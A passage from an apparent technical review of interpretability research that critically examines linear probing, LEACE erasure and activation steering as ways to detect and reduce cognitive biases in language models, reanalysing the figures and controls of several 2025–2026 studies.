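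*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the tests and added two gentler erasure methods, both of which remove few directions. For each class, mean projection takes the average activation, subtracts the average of all the other classes, and removes the resulting direction. That is one direction per class, at most 45 in these tests. I give the formula for LEACE below. The table shows word accuracy after targeted erasure, then after random erasure of the same size.

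| Method | Syntactic relation | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated classifiers | 8.7% / 4.7% | 14.6% / 4.9% | 73.0% / 90.2% |
| Mean projection | 79.5% / 94.0% | 65.4% / 93.9% | 86.9% / 94.1% |
| LEACE | 86.8% / 93.7% | 71.0% / 94.0% | 90.2% / 94.0% |

With the original method, random removal lowered accuracy more than targeted removal in two of the three tests, so those two tests don't show whether the model uses the information. With the newer methods, random removal lowered accuracy by less than half a point, and targeted removal always lowered it more. BERT does seem to use parts of speech to predict words, but erasing the fine-grained categories lowers accuracy by 23 to 29 points, not the 82 that Elazar and colleagues first measured.

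Random directions are still a lenient comparison. Activations often vary much more along the difference between two class averages than along a random direction, so removing that difference takes away more of their total variation. A stricter control would remove directions that are unrelated to the property but along which the activations vary equally strongly.

### What LEACE removes and what it leaves

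LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, makes the class averages equal, so that a linear classifier can only guess, while changing the activations as little as possible. For a property with two values, such as anchored and control, the general formula in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) reduces to

h′ = h − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

where h is the activation, μ the average of all activations, δ the difference between the two class averages, and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers in the activation vary together. The fraction measures how far h leans toward one of the classes, and LEACE subtracts that multiple of δ.

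Plain ablation along δ also makes the two averages equal, but it removes all variation in that direction, including variation unrelated to the property. According to *MidSteer* (2026), ablation and LEACE coincide if the activations have an average of zero and vary equally in every direction. Otherwise LEACE makes the smaller change.

LEACE does not remove information that only a non-linear rule can recover, and the later layers of a language model are non-linear. Its guarantee also concerns averages over all the data, so the property may still be recoverable within one type of question. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* adds that even a linear score can rank the two classes better than chance after their averages are equal. A bias that survives LEACE may therefore depend on information the method left behind, or on a copy of the erased information at another layer or word position.

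### The realization effect in Gemma

People tend to take more risk after a loss that is still open, such as a fall in shares they have not sold, than after one they have settled. Economists call this the realization effect. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) tested whether language models behave this way, whether a loss's status as open or settled can be decoded from a model's internals, and whether changing that status there changes the model's bets.

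In the first test, 25 models chose a wager from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk level from 1 to 5 after various gains and losses. The wording affected their answers, but not in the way it affects people. For example, the models bet more after large settled losses than after small ones, whereas people bet less after settling a loss.

They then studied the activations of Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model from Google. They computed the average difference in activations at layer 18 across 756 pairs of prompts that differed in whether an outcome was open or settled. On 756 new pairs, the settled version scored higher along the direction of this difference 91.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On 324 pairs that asked for a wager or an investment decision, the settled version scored higher 80.6% of the time, and the average separation was only a third as large. On 40 further pairs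 written by another model, DeepSeek, the settled version scored higher in 92.9% of the 28 general pairs and 75.0% of the 12 betting pairs.

A stronger signal did not predict a different wager once Walsh and Barkett accounted for the topic, the amount and similar features. Prompts that scored one standard deviation higher had wagers 84 francs larger before this adjustment and 5 francs larger after it, a difference indistinguishable from zero. Within pairs, the difference in score had a correlation of only 0.07 with the difference in wager.

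Finally, they steered Gemma along the direction at the last word position. Positive strengths push toward "settled" and negative ones toward "open". The table shows changes from the unsteered answers to the same prompts.

| Steering strength | Answers compared | Mean change in wager (francs) | Mean change in risk level | Median change in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | 478 | +11.80 | +0.094 | 0 |
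| +50 | 476 | +7.24 | +0.013 | 0 |
| +75 | 483 | +8.21 | −0.025 | 0 |
| +100 | 478 | +15.24 | −0.050 | 0 |
| +150 | 473 | +12.80 | −0.080 | 0 |

If the direction controlled the wagers, steering along it with opposite signs should have moved them in opposite ways. Instead, the mean wager rose slightly in both cases and the median did not move. The result for risk levels is a little less clear. Their mean change falls steadily as the steering strength goes from −50 to +150, which could be a very weak effect in the direction seen in humans. It could also be noise, since Walsh and Barkett give no confidence intervals.

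They argue that the push cannot have been too weak, because there was no reversal. I find this unconvincing by the report's standards, because a push too weak to matter would leave only noise, which need not produce a reversal.

They tried only one negative strength, and it was one of the smallest. Each comparison excluded about a quarter of the 648 prompts because an answer was missing or unusable.

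The positive control, a test meant to show that the intervention can change something, was weak too. Walsh and Barkett asked Gemma to label each scenario as open or settled. Without steering, it chose "settled" in 14.0% of cases. This rose to 19.8% at a strength of +100 and fell to 12.0% at −100. Both changes went the right way, but without steering Gemma chose the correct one of the two labels only 52.0% of the time. The control also used a slightly different direction, and some of its prompts contained the instructions twice.

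Gemma may represent whether an outcome is settled without using that information to choose a wager. This is the most natural reading of the result, but the experiment cannot establish it, because the same steering barely changed even Gemma's answers to a direct question about whether the outcome was settled. The models also did not show the human realization effect, so there was no effect to remove. The result is a good reason not to assume that a model uses whatever information can be read from it, but it provides little evidence about a model that does have the bias.

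### Overthinking in medical questions

*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) studied an error that the model certainly makes. Llama-3.1-8B answered each of 10,178 multiple-choice medical questions ten times. When at least six of the ten answers to a question were correct, Liu labelled any wrong answer longer than 200 tokens "overthinking". Over 99% of all wrong answers were that long, so in practice the label means a wrong answer to a question that the model usually gets right.

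A linear probe distinguished overthinking errors from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, less than five points above the 66.7% achieved by always guessing "other". The probe correctly classified 90% of the other errors but only 34% of the overthinking ones. It also used activations from the last token of the finished response. A probe at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, had a balanced accuracy of 54.4%, where chance is 50%. The signal may therefore be partly a record of how the answer turned out, and changing such a record would not correct the answer.

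Liu tried 29 steering configurations on 1,273 test questions, varying the direction, the layers and the strength. None significantly improved accuracy. The largest gain was 1.8 points, with an interval from −0.8 to +4.4, and steering along a direction shared by all types of error lowered accuracy by 12.1 points. The steering was strong enough to change 38 to 56% of the answers in the three conditions that Liu examined more closely, but the changes did not favour correct answers.

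To check the code, Liu used the same method to make the model refuse requests. In the best setting, refusals rose from 4 to 9 out of 50 borderline requests. Seven requests drew more refusals when the model was steered toward refusal than when it was steered away, and none drew fewer (p = 0.008, one-sided). This positive control worked, but the task was much easier. The first few words largely settle whether the model refuses, whereas a medical answer depends on a long chain of reasoning. The refusal test also used later layers and mostly stronger steering.

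Ablating the overthinking direction at layer 16 lowered accuracy by 3.6 points (p = 0.010). It corrected 131 answers and made 177 correct ones wrong. On a subset of 300 questions, accuracy fell by 3.9 points, while ablating each of ten random directions changed it by +0.3 points on average and −2.0 at worst. The overthinking direction therefore lowered accuracy more than any of the random ones, but this would happen by chance one time in eleven, so testing more random directions would have made the comparison stronger.

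Liu's abstract calls this erasure LEACE, but according to a footnote it was plain ablation along the difference between averages. A variant that partly adjusts for covariance led to a drop of 2.1 points, which was not significant. Some of the 3.6-point drop may therefore come from removing useful variation that LEACE would have left alone.

Liu favors the explanation that the overthinking signal is entangled with the computation that produces correct answers. About 88% of the signal's direction, measured by squared length, lies along the direction shared by all types of error. By the same measure, the refusal direction is 99.9% separate from that shared direction, and Liu suggests that this separateness might predict whether steering works. But a random direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions would also score above 99%, and steering along random directions does not produce refusals.

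One intervention did raise accuracy, by 2.8 points (p = 0.025). Liu trained a small non-linear network to move the activations of overthinking errors toward the average for correct answers. It corrected 140 answers but made 104 correct ones wrong. This suggests that part of the earlier failure was due to adding the same vector every time, not to a lack of useful information.

### What a null result can mean

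When steering has no effect, the model may not use the representation. The evidence for this is strongest when erasing the representation does not hurt the model's performance, the effect is estimated precisely, and the same kind of intervention at the same place changes something else. The evidence on phrase boundaries in BERT comes close to this standard.

*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) provides another example from early in training. The study covers six sizes of Pythia, a family of open models with snapshots saved during training, at eight stages each. After 1,000 training steps, probes could already identify the target of simple tasks with an AUROC of at least 0.99. At that point, the largest model's own answers scored 0.524, barely better than chance, so the information was present before the model could make much use of it.

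Alternatively, the representation may be entangled with something necessary for correct answers. Steering can then correct some answers and spoil as many others, leaving average accuracy unchanged. Liu's results fit this pattern, but they could also occur if the direction itself is necessary for correct reasoning. Counting corrected and spoiled answers separately can distinguish effects that cancel out from no effect.

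Steering may also fail because the intervention is poor. By the end of training, the answers of Xun's largest model had an AUROC of 0.909, so it must have been using information about the target. Yet pushing along the probe's direction still had no more effect than pushing along random directions. The same was true for 43 of the 48 combinations of model size and training stage. For the fully trained models, the likelier explanation is that the probe's direction was the wrong one to push along.

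Later layers can also undo the effect of steering. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering at a single layer changed the probe readings there, but the change disappeared within a few layers and the model's behaviour stayed the same. Steering a range of layers made the change persist through to the output.

Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026), in *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, found a similar result in speech recognition, where error rates differ between groups of speakers. In one model, they shifted the activations for male speakers toward those for female speakers. At the next layer, a probe classified 99.87% of the recordings as female, up from 8.09%. By the last layer, the figure was 40.56%, compared with 39.67% without the shift, and the word error rate had risen slightly, from 36.76% to 36.88%. A probe applied just after an intervention can therefore suggest that it worked even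 when it barely changes the output.

Averaging over questions can also hide an effect. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, steered three models toward treating a fact as unknown. "I don't know" answers increased by 18 to 44 points on questions where the model's wrong answers varied from one attempt to the next, but by only 2 to 5 points where it kept repeating the same wrong answer. Anchoring also seems to depend on uncertainty, so testing it on questions the model answers confidently might show no effect.

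### The best place to read is often not the best place to steer

A good probe direction can be a poor steering direction because it can include activations that the bias doesn't change. Suppose an anchor raises one number in the activations, A, by 1. A also varies with prompt length, and another number, B, tracks only length. The best way to detect the anchor is to compute A − B, which cancels the effect of length. But the anchor changes only A. Steering along A − B would raise A and lower B, so it would also change the model's information about length.

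Sadeghi and Becker tested this with a family of directions,

w = (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹ δ

where δ is again the difference between the class averages, Σ_W is the covariance within the classes, and I is the identity matrix. With a small λ, the direction adjusts for how activations vary, as A − B does. With a large λ, it approaches δ itself. They compared all directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount, so that no direction could win just by disturbing the model more.

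For truthfulness and sentiment, the directions that worked best for steering were closer to δ than those that worked best for probing in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and property. LEACE already makes this distinction, since it measures the property along Σ⁻¹δ but subtracts along δ.

Probe weights are also a poor guide to which features matter. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, intervened on the sparse-autoencoder features most closely aligned with a truth probe and reversed the model's behaviour in 6.1% of cases. Taking into account how active the features were when choosing them raised this to 17.6%. The gap between what can be decoded and what affects the output also varies between models. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), relations between broader and narrower concepts were decodable in all four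 models tested, but the decoded directions had little influence on the words Qwen3 14B predicted.

The best layers for probing and for steering can also differ. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang et al., 2026) studied emotions in three models that process text, sound and images. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, probes detected emotions best at the last of the 28 layers. Steering toward joy at that layer raised the measured probability of joy in the output by 0.02, the same increase as steering in a random direction. Steering toward joy at four earlier layers together raised it by 0.55.

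Wang and colleagues describe this as a 26-fold gap, but that figure compares one layer with four. Steering only at layer 18 raised the probability by 0.15, about seven times the effect at the last layer, though the interval just includes zero. The pattern across models is more persuasive. The best layer for steering was always between 48% and 74% of the way through the network, while the best layer for probing ranged from 29% to 100%.

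The layer where probes are most accurate is sometimes, but not always, close to the layer where steering works best. In the speech model Whisper, Bourrel and colleagues' probes for the speaker's sex were most accurate at layer 9, but steering worked best at layer 23, and probe accuracy was unrelated to steering success across layers. In HuBERT, another speech model, probes for age were most accurate at layer 13 and steering worked best at layer 12, and layers with better probes also tended to be better for steering. Probe accuracy can therefore suggest where to start, but researchers should choose the layer by how steering there affects the model's answers, using prompts that they leave out of the final test.

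## Steering answers away from a bias

Once researchers have a direction that separates biased from unbiased prompts, they can use it to push the model away from the biased side. Researchers report large reductions in bias from published experiments of this kind. However, the standard method subtracts the same vector for every prompt, which limits how it can change a bias effect.

### From pairs of prompts to steered answers

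The most common method is called contrastive activation addition. Applied to a bias, it has five steps:

1. Collect pairs of prompts that differ in the bias, such as anchored and control versions of many estimation questions.
2. Run the model on both prompts of each pair and record the residual stream at each layer, usually at the last token.
3. Average the differences over the N pairs to get v = (1/N) · Σ (h_i,biased − h_i,control).
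4. Choose a layer and a steering strength α by trying several on prompts set aside for this purpose.
5. Run the model on new prompts and replace h with h′ = h − αv at the chosen layer, either at the last token or at every token.

The same α can produce a small push in one study and a large one in another. Some researchers multiply the raw average difference by α, while others first scale v to length 1. Activations also differ in length between layers and models. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) therefore reports the length of the added vector divided by the average length of the unsteered activations at that layer, so a ratio of 0.1 is a small push in any model.

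### What subtracting the same vector cannot do

Let h_T be the activation at the last token of the triggered prompt and h_C the activation at the last token of the control prompt. After steering, the difference between them is

(h_T − αv) − (h_C − αv) = h_T − h_C

The steering vector cancels out, whatever its direction and strength. At the steered layer, the two runs are exactly as far apart as before.

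Let f(h) be the answer that the remaining layers compute from h. If f were linear, so that f(h) = w·h + c, steering would shift both answers by the same amount, and the bias effect would be w·(h_T − h_C) at every steering strength. In the African example, steering that lowered the anchored answer from 60 to 42 would also lower the control answer from 42 to 24. The bias effect would still be 18, although the steering would look completely successful if we checked only the anchored answer.

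Steering every token does not avoid the problem, even though the triggered prompt has extra tokens. Attention takes a weighted average over earlier positions, with weights that add up to 1. Subtracting the same vector at every position therefore shifts every average by the same amount, as long as the weights don't change.

The remaining layers of a real model are not linear, so the bias effect can change. For a small α, the change is approximately

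−α · v · [∇f(h_T) − ∇f(h_C)]

where ∇f(h) lists how quickly the answer changes with each number in h. Steering shrinks a positive bias effect only if v has a stronger influence on the triggered answer than on the control answer. Nothing in the five steps selects for this, because they never use the later layers' response to v.

A bias effect can also shrink for an uninteresting reason. Suppose that a model answers a yes-or-no question, that its probability of "yes" is 1/(1 + e^−x), and that a trigger raises the score x from 0 to 2. Steering then subtracts a constant from both scores:

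| Subtracted from x | "Yes" without trigger | "Yes" with trigger | Bias effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 88.1% | 38.1 |
| 4 | 1.8% | 11.9% | 10.1 |
| 6 | 0.2% | 1.8% | 1.6 |

The trigger still raises the score by 2 in every row, but the measured effect nearly disappears because the model now almost always answers "no". Similarly, the other intervention made a model answer 75 regardless of the prompt.

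Projecting a direction out, by contrast, can change the difference between the runs directly. Take a direction d of length 1, and suppose the activation's coordinate along d is 5 in the triggered run and 1 in the control run:

| Operation | Triggered run | Control run | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Subtract 4d | 1 | −3 | 4 |
| Project d out | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set the coordinate to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

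Subtraction moves the triggered run to where the control run was, but it also moves the control run to a place the model may never reach by itself. Projection removes the whole difference between the two runs along d. The last operation also removes this difference, but leaves the control run unchanged. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (Ogasawara, Oozeer et al., 2026) proposes this operation as an alternative to adding a vector, and computes it as h′ = h + (c − h·d)d, where c is the target coordinate. In the paper's tests, it changed behaviour about as well as adding a vector, but the tests did not compare triggered with control prompts.

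Both alternatives also erase unrelated variation along d, and neither affects a trigger that acts through other directions. Another way around the limit is to steer conditionally, subtracting v only when a detector flags the prompt as containing the trigger. The result depends on how good the detector is.

### Judging arguments by their plausibility

People tend to accept an argument as logically valid when its conclusion is believable, and language models often do the same. Researchers call this a content effect. Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce it in eight Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 9 billion parameters (*Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*).

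They filled 24 logical schemes with nouns from WordNet, a dictionary that records which concepts are kinds of others. This gave about 16,000 short arguments, which varied in both validity and plausibility. For example, "All apples are edible fruits. All apples are fruits. All edible fruits are fruits" has a true conclusion that does not follow from the premises. A model had to answer "valid" or "invalid" based only on the argument's form.

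They computed the steering vector from 2,400 training arguments by subtracting the average activation before wrong answers from the average before correct ones. They then added α times this vector at the last token, in the third quarter of the layers, and tried values of α from −3 to 3 on 2,400 test arguments. The table shows the best α for each model without examples in the prompt.

| Model | Best α | Accuracy | Content effect |
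|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.9 | 58.2% → 73.6% | 44.0 → 6.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0 | 77.8% | 17.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.9 | 78.3% → 85.1% | 30.8 → 14.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +1.8 | 73.3% → 74.1% | 32.4 → 20.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.6 | 85.0% → 83.3% | 8.5 → 1.9 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | +0.3 | 75.7% → 77.8% | 14.4 → 12.9 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0 | 85.3% | 7.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.5 | 88.9% → 89.9% | 5.4 → 1.0 |

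The accuracy gains for Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B are large. A positive α pushes toward the activations that preceded correct answers, yet two models did best with a negative α. Valentino and colleagues found that negative values generally raised accuracy on valid arguments and positive values raised it on invalid ones, which likely explains this result. The vector seems to shift the model between the answers "valid" and "invalid", which can help a model that gives one of them too often.

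Their measure of the content effect cannot tell such a shift from a weaker influence of plausibility. It averages the accuracy gap between plausible and implausible arguments with the gaps between valid and invalid arguments at each level of plausibility. Consider two extreme models:

| Accuracy on | Always answers "valid" | Answers by plausibility alone |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible, valid | 100% | 100% |
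| Plausible, invalid | 0% | 0% |
| Implausible, valid | 100% | 0% |
| Implausible, invalid | 0% | 100% |

Both models are right half the time on plausible arguments and half the time on implausible ones, and in each group their accuracy differs by 100 points between valid and invalid arguments. A measure that ignores the sign of these gaps gives both models the same content effect, although plausibility has no influence on one model's answers and completely determines the other's. A more direct measure would compare how often a model answers "valid" to plausible and implausible arguments of the same form.

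Valentino and colleagues chose the α with the highest ratio of accuracy to content effect, which can favor a less accurate model. With four examples in the prompt, steering lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 40.6% to 30.7%, on a task where guessing gives 50%. The ratio still rose, because the content effect fell from 20.3 to 14.8. For Qwen2.5 7B without examples, the ratio rose by 468% while accuracy rose by one percentage point.

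Valentino and colleagues used a conditional steering method, K-CAST, for the two models that a fixed vector did not help. K-CAST compares a new argument's activation with stored activations from the training set. If most of the nearest stored activations came from valid arguments, it steers toward "valid", and otherwise toward "invalid". Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy rose from 77.8% to 92.6%, and its content effect fell from 17.5 to 4.0. A simpler method, which compares the activation with one average per class, raised accuracy only to 81.0% and lowered the content effect only to 15.7. In Qwen2.5 3B, K-CAST left accuracy at 85.3% and lowered the content effect from 7.1 to 5.2.

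K-CAST avoids the limit on fixed vectors by classifying each argument as valid or invalid and pushing the model toward that verdict. Its success shows that Llama's activations contain more information about validity than Llama's answers reflect, but plausibility may still influence the model's own judgment. A useful baseline would be to give the classifier's verdict as the answer, with no steering.

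The side effects varied by model. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose on English text by 2.0% for Llama 3.2 1B, 4.0% for Qwen2.5 7B and 8.6% for Gemma 2 9B. On Chinese text, it rose by 12.3% for Gemma. On ProntoQA, a different reasoning test, accuracy rose by 4.0 points for Llama and 2.8 for Qwen but fell by 10.0 for Gemma.

Valentino and colleagues do not mention a random-direction control or a separate set of arguments for choosing the steering strength, α. Choosing the best α on the test set can hardly explain a gain of 15 points, but it could explain part of the gains of one or two points.

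### Steering against four families of bias

Huang and colleagues steered Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B against all four families in their benchmark. They used the redesigned prompts to compute a vector v, the average difference between advice to trust a heuristic and advice to doubt it. They scaled v to length 1 and subtracted αv at every token. They tested 31 values of α from 0 to 3 at three early layers per model, with 100 test items per family.

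The bias score is the share of answers that count as biased. A judgment answer counts if the trigger changes it, and a comparison counts if the model chooses by position instead of content. A social answer counts if it names someone when the facts do not settle the question, and a survey answer counts if it reflects a preference for a position. The main result is a reduction of 26 to 32%. The paper reports a fall of 0.062 in the score as 6%, so these figures appear to be percentage points.

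The abstract says that steering achieved this reduction while preserving capability on 25 benchmarks, with negligible losses for Llama. But the strengths behind the two claims are different:

| Model and family | α for headline reduction | α in benchmark test | Bias reduction at benchmark α (points) | Mean change in benchmark accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, judgment | 2.6 | 0.1 | 6.2 | +0.1 |
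| Llama, information processing | 3.0 | 0.1 | 4.7 | +0.3 |
| Llama, social | 1.7 | 0.1 | 8.7 | −0.9 |
| Llama, response | 1.6 | 0.1 | 7.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen, judgment | 3.0 | 2.2 | 13.5 | −19.0 |
| Qwen, information processing | 3.0 | 1.8 | 12.8 | −10.8 |
| Qwen, social | 0.4 | 0.1 | 14.3 | −0.3 |
| Qwen, response | 0.3 | 0.1 | 15.1 | −1.1 |

Steering lowered Llama's bias score by 5 to 9 points at a strength that preserved its capabilities. The headline reductions needed 16 to 30 times that strength. For Qwen's judgment biases, even a strength below the one used for the headline result lowered capability scores by 19 points on average and by 50.5 points on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions.

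Steering may have badly damaged Llama at the headline strengths. Huang and colleagues chose the benchmark strengths by requiring the model to keep at least half of its accuracy on a short quiz. For Llama they chose α = 0.1, the smallest strength above zero in their grid. They report that the bias score falls steadily as α rises, so a larger α would have been chosen if it had met the accuracy requirement. In an early trial with questions such as "What is the capital of France?", accuracy fell from 100% to 6.7% at α = 0.5 and to zero at α = 1.0 and above.

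The paper states that each increase of 0.1 in α lowers the bias score by 0.068. At that rate, the score would fall by more than 1 at α = 1.5, which is impossible for a share of answers. If 0.068 is the drop per unit of α, the score would fall by about 0.10, close to the 0.12 in the control experiments.

### Random vectors worked about as well

Huang and colleagues compared each learned vector with 100 random vectors of equal length, using α = 1.5 and 50 test items per family. The table shows by how many points each lowered the bias score.

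| Family | Llama: learned / random | p | Qwen: learned / random | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment | 12.1 / 11.1 | 0.63 | 12.0 / 12.3 | 0.87 |
| Information processing | 11.6 / 8.7 | 0.19 | 11.7 / 10.0 | 0.45 |
| Social | 11.8 / 10.0 | 0.37 | 11.9 / 11.4 | 0.84 |
| Response | 13.0 / 14.5 | 0.51 | 12.0 / 12.2 | 0.94 |

On average, random vectors achieved 94% of the learned vectors' effect, and no comparison between the two came close to significance. Neither did any comparison between the learned vectors and vectors constructed to be perpendicular to them. Vectors learned for a different family of bias worked about as well, lowering the score by 13 points compared with 14 for the matching family (p = 0.61).

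Random vectors did better than learned directions in three of the eight comparisons, and the average advantage of learned directions in the table is 0.7 points. A learned vector would win at least five of eight comparisons 36% of the time by chance. Yet according to the main text, learned directions "consistently achieve 1.6% greater reduction", and the appendix describes the advantage as systematic and unidirectional. The 1.6 figure may include the perpendicular vectors, whose effects the paper does not list.

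A better interpretation, given in the appendix, is that any large enough disturbance lowers the score. Llama and Qwen also responded similarly to increasing steering strength (a correlation of 0.62) although their vectors were unrelated, which Huang and colleagues take to suggest a shared functional organisation. But if any large enough disturbance lowers the score, the two curves will resemble each other whether or not the models represent biases in similar ways.

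### How a random vector can lower a bias score

Rescaling may be part of the explanation. Before each attention and feed-forward step, Llama and Qwen models scale the activation to a standard size. Suppose steering adds a random vector that is as long as the activation and perpendicular to it. The sum is √2 times as long as the original activation, so rescaling shrinks the difference between triggered and control runs to about 71% of its size without steering. This weakens the influence of the trigger and of everything else in the prompt, including the question.

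The scoring can also make a damaged model look unbiased. In Huang and colleagues' comparison task, a model must answer "System Star" or "System Square", and the test swaps which option comes first. A model that always answers "System Star" gets a bias score of zero because its answer doesn't depend on the order. A model that answers 50% to every judgment question shows no effect of any trigger. In the social questions, an answer too garbled to name anyone may count as unbiased.

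Reversing the sign of a steering vector v is an easy way to check whether it acts on the bias or just disrupts the model. If v acts on the bias, adding it should raise the bias score and subtracting it should lower the score. If both lower the score, the model is probably just responding to the disruption. Accuracy on control prompts and the share of unreadable answers also help detect disruption.

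The control experiments do not prove that learned and random vectors are equally good. With 50 items, one changed answer moves the score by 2 points, so the average advantage of 0.7 points is about a third of an answer. If a learned vector made eight answers unbiased and two biased, the net improvement would be 12 points, with a 95% interval from about 0 to 24. For any one family, the vector could be twice as effective as random ones or have no effect.

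If the eight comparisons were independent, averaging them would narrow the margin to about 4 points. So an advantage of a few points remains possible at α = 1.5, but one of 10 points is unlikely. To show that two kinds of vector are practically equal, researchers would have to state in advance how large a difference matters and then find an interval that excludes it.

### What a random-direction control can show

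In other experiments, learned vectors clearly outperformed random ones. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) steered Qwen3-14B against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user regardless of the facts. They measured how much steering changed the score difference between the better answer and the sycophantic one. Like Sadeghi and Becker, they set the strengths so that every vector disturbed the model's output on unrelated text about equally.

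The learned vector had an effect of 4.23. They compared it with 320 vectors from each of three sources:

| Source of comparison vectors | 95th percentile of effect | Vectors with a larger effect than the learned one | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 2.35 | 0 | 0.009 |
| Random directions among the eight along which activations vary most | 3.84 | 0 | 0.009 |
| The same prompt pairs with randomly swapped labels | 4.12 | 4 | 0.016 |

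At the threshold of 0.01, the learned vector passed the comparisons with random directions but failed the one with swapped labels. Passing the random comparisons rules out general disturbance, but it is a weak test of whether the vector captures the intended concept, because a random vector in a space of thousands of dimensions is almost perpendicular to any given vector.

Swapping labels is stricter because it keeps more of the original construction, but this also makes it harder to interpret. If most pairs differ along a common direction, the swapped differences do not cancel completely. The remainder often points along v or against it, and rescaling makes it strong again. A quarter of the label-swapped vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the learned vector. The four that outperformed the learned vector were nearly copies of it, with similarities from 0.80 to 0.93.

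Luo and colleagues show that the spread of these similarities is approximately

A = rms(d_i · u) / rms(‖d_i‖)

where d_i is the activation difference for pair i, u is the learned direction scaled to length 1, and rms is the square root of the average square. The number of pairs cancels out, so collecting more of them does not solve the problem. In this experiment A was 0.61, close to the measured spread of 0.58. Reporting A requires no further runs of the model.

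A vector can also pass every random control and still steer something other than the bias. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built vectors from questions about whether behaviour is taboo, normal or expected, always labelling these options A, B and C. They then relabelled the options so that A meant "expected" and C meant "normal". A vector built to push from "taboo" toward "expected" still pushed toward C, the old letter for "expected". With the effect of random vectors subtracted, the score difference moved 3.00 toward the old letter and 0.33 away from the intended meaning.

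A component with only 15.4% of the vector's squared length produced 96.3% of the push toward the letter. On a set of moral judgments, however, steering followed the meaning more than the letter. A study of a multiple-choice bias should therefore shuffle the labels both when building the vector and when testing it.

This matters for *CBMAS* (Ismail, Kuang and colleagues, 2026), which steered GPT-2 Small, a much older and smaller model, toward reassuring replies. Increasing the steering strength raised the model's preference for the reassuring option, while random and perpendicular vectors left it flat. These control results differ from Huang and colleagues', but the two may not conflict, because *CBMAS* measured a preference that can move in either direction, so a disturbance does not automatically look like success. In the *CBMAS* prompts, the reassuring reply is also always option A, and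 each training pair differs only in whether it ends with A or B, so the vector may simply make the model prefer the letter A.

The effect of a steering vector is also poor evidence of how a model normally produces an answer if the vector is far larger than natural changes in activation. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested vectors that make a model perform a task, such as putting verbs into the past tense. The effective vectors were 77 times as long as the natural change in activation in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. Shrunk to the natural size, they had little effect. At full size, Llama responded specifically to the task's own vector, but Qwen also responded to several other structured vectors of the same length.

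Even a specific effect does not establish that the model represents a trait along v, because many directions can have the same effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, added random perpendicular vectors to v and found that this barely changed the steered texts' scores on traits such as politeness. They did not test the random vectors alone. In one case, two vectors with a cosine similarity of −0.54 had similar effects, which may mean that neither had much effect.

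### When steering is reliable

Steering can improve the average result and still backfire on individual prompts. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, the average effect was 4.23 in the right direction, but at least seven of the 128 test items moved by 1.5 or more in the wrong direction.

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat to find ways to predict such failures from the training data. Steering was more reliable when the activation differences of individual pairs pointed in similar directions. If the directions vary, their average may describe none of the pairs well. Steering was also more reliable when the two groups of activations overlapped little along v, although Huang and colleagues' vectors show that good separation does not guarantee reliable steering. Braun also built vectors from seven types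 of prompt. These pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, and they tended to fail on the same behaviours.

Increasing the steering strength does not always increase the effect. Ogasawara and colleagues steered Llama 2 7B Chat along a direction for seeking power. The effect levelled off below α = −0.6, peaked near 0.5 and then declined. Other traits had different usable ranges, so a single strength for all biases will be too weak for some and too strong for others.

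Ogasawara and colleagues also found a side effect that capability benchmarks would miss. Steering against sycophancy lowered the model's sycophancy score from 85.0 to 46.0, but it also lowered the warmth score from 61.5 to 26.5 because the directions for the two traits overlap. When the researchers transformed the activations to remove this overlap and steered toward warmth at the same time, the warmth score reached 42 to 43, compared with 30 using ordinary vectors.

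The effect of steering also varies by model. In *Auditing Framing-Sensitive Behavioral Instability in Large Language Models for Mental Health Interactions* (2026), researchers subtracted directions associated with how users frame their messages. Doing this at moderate strength changed the replies of Mistral-7B and Qwen-1.5B in particular, but had less effect on some other models.

Raj's procedure deals with several of these problems by fixing everything before the final test. For seven behaviours in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, he used one set of prompts to choose the layer. He then chose the strength with the largest effect among those that kept losses on three benchmarks within a limit. He tested the chosen vector and strength on new prompts and new benchmark questions. An intervention passed if the 95% interval for its effect excluded zero and the intervals for all three benchmarks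 excluded a loss above the limit.

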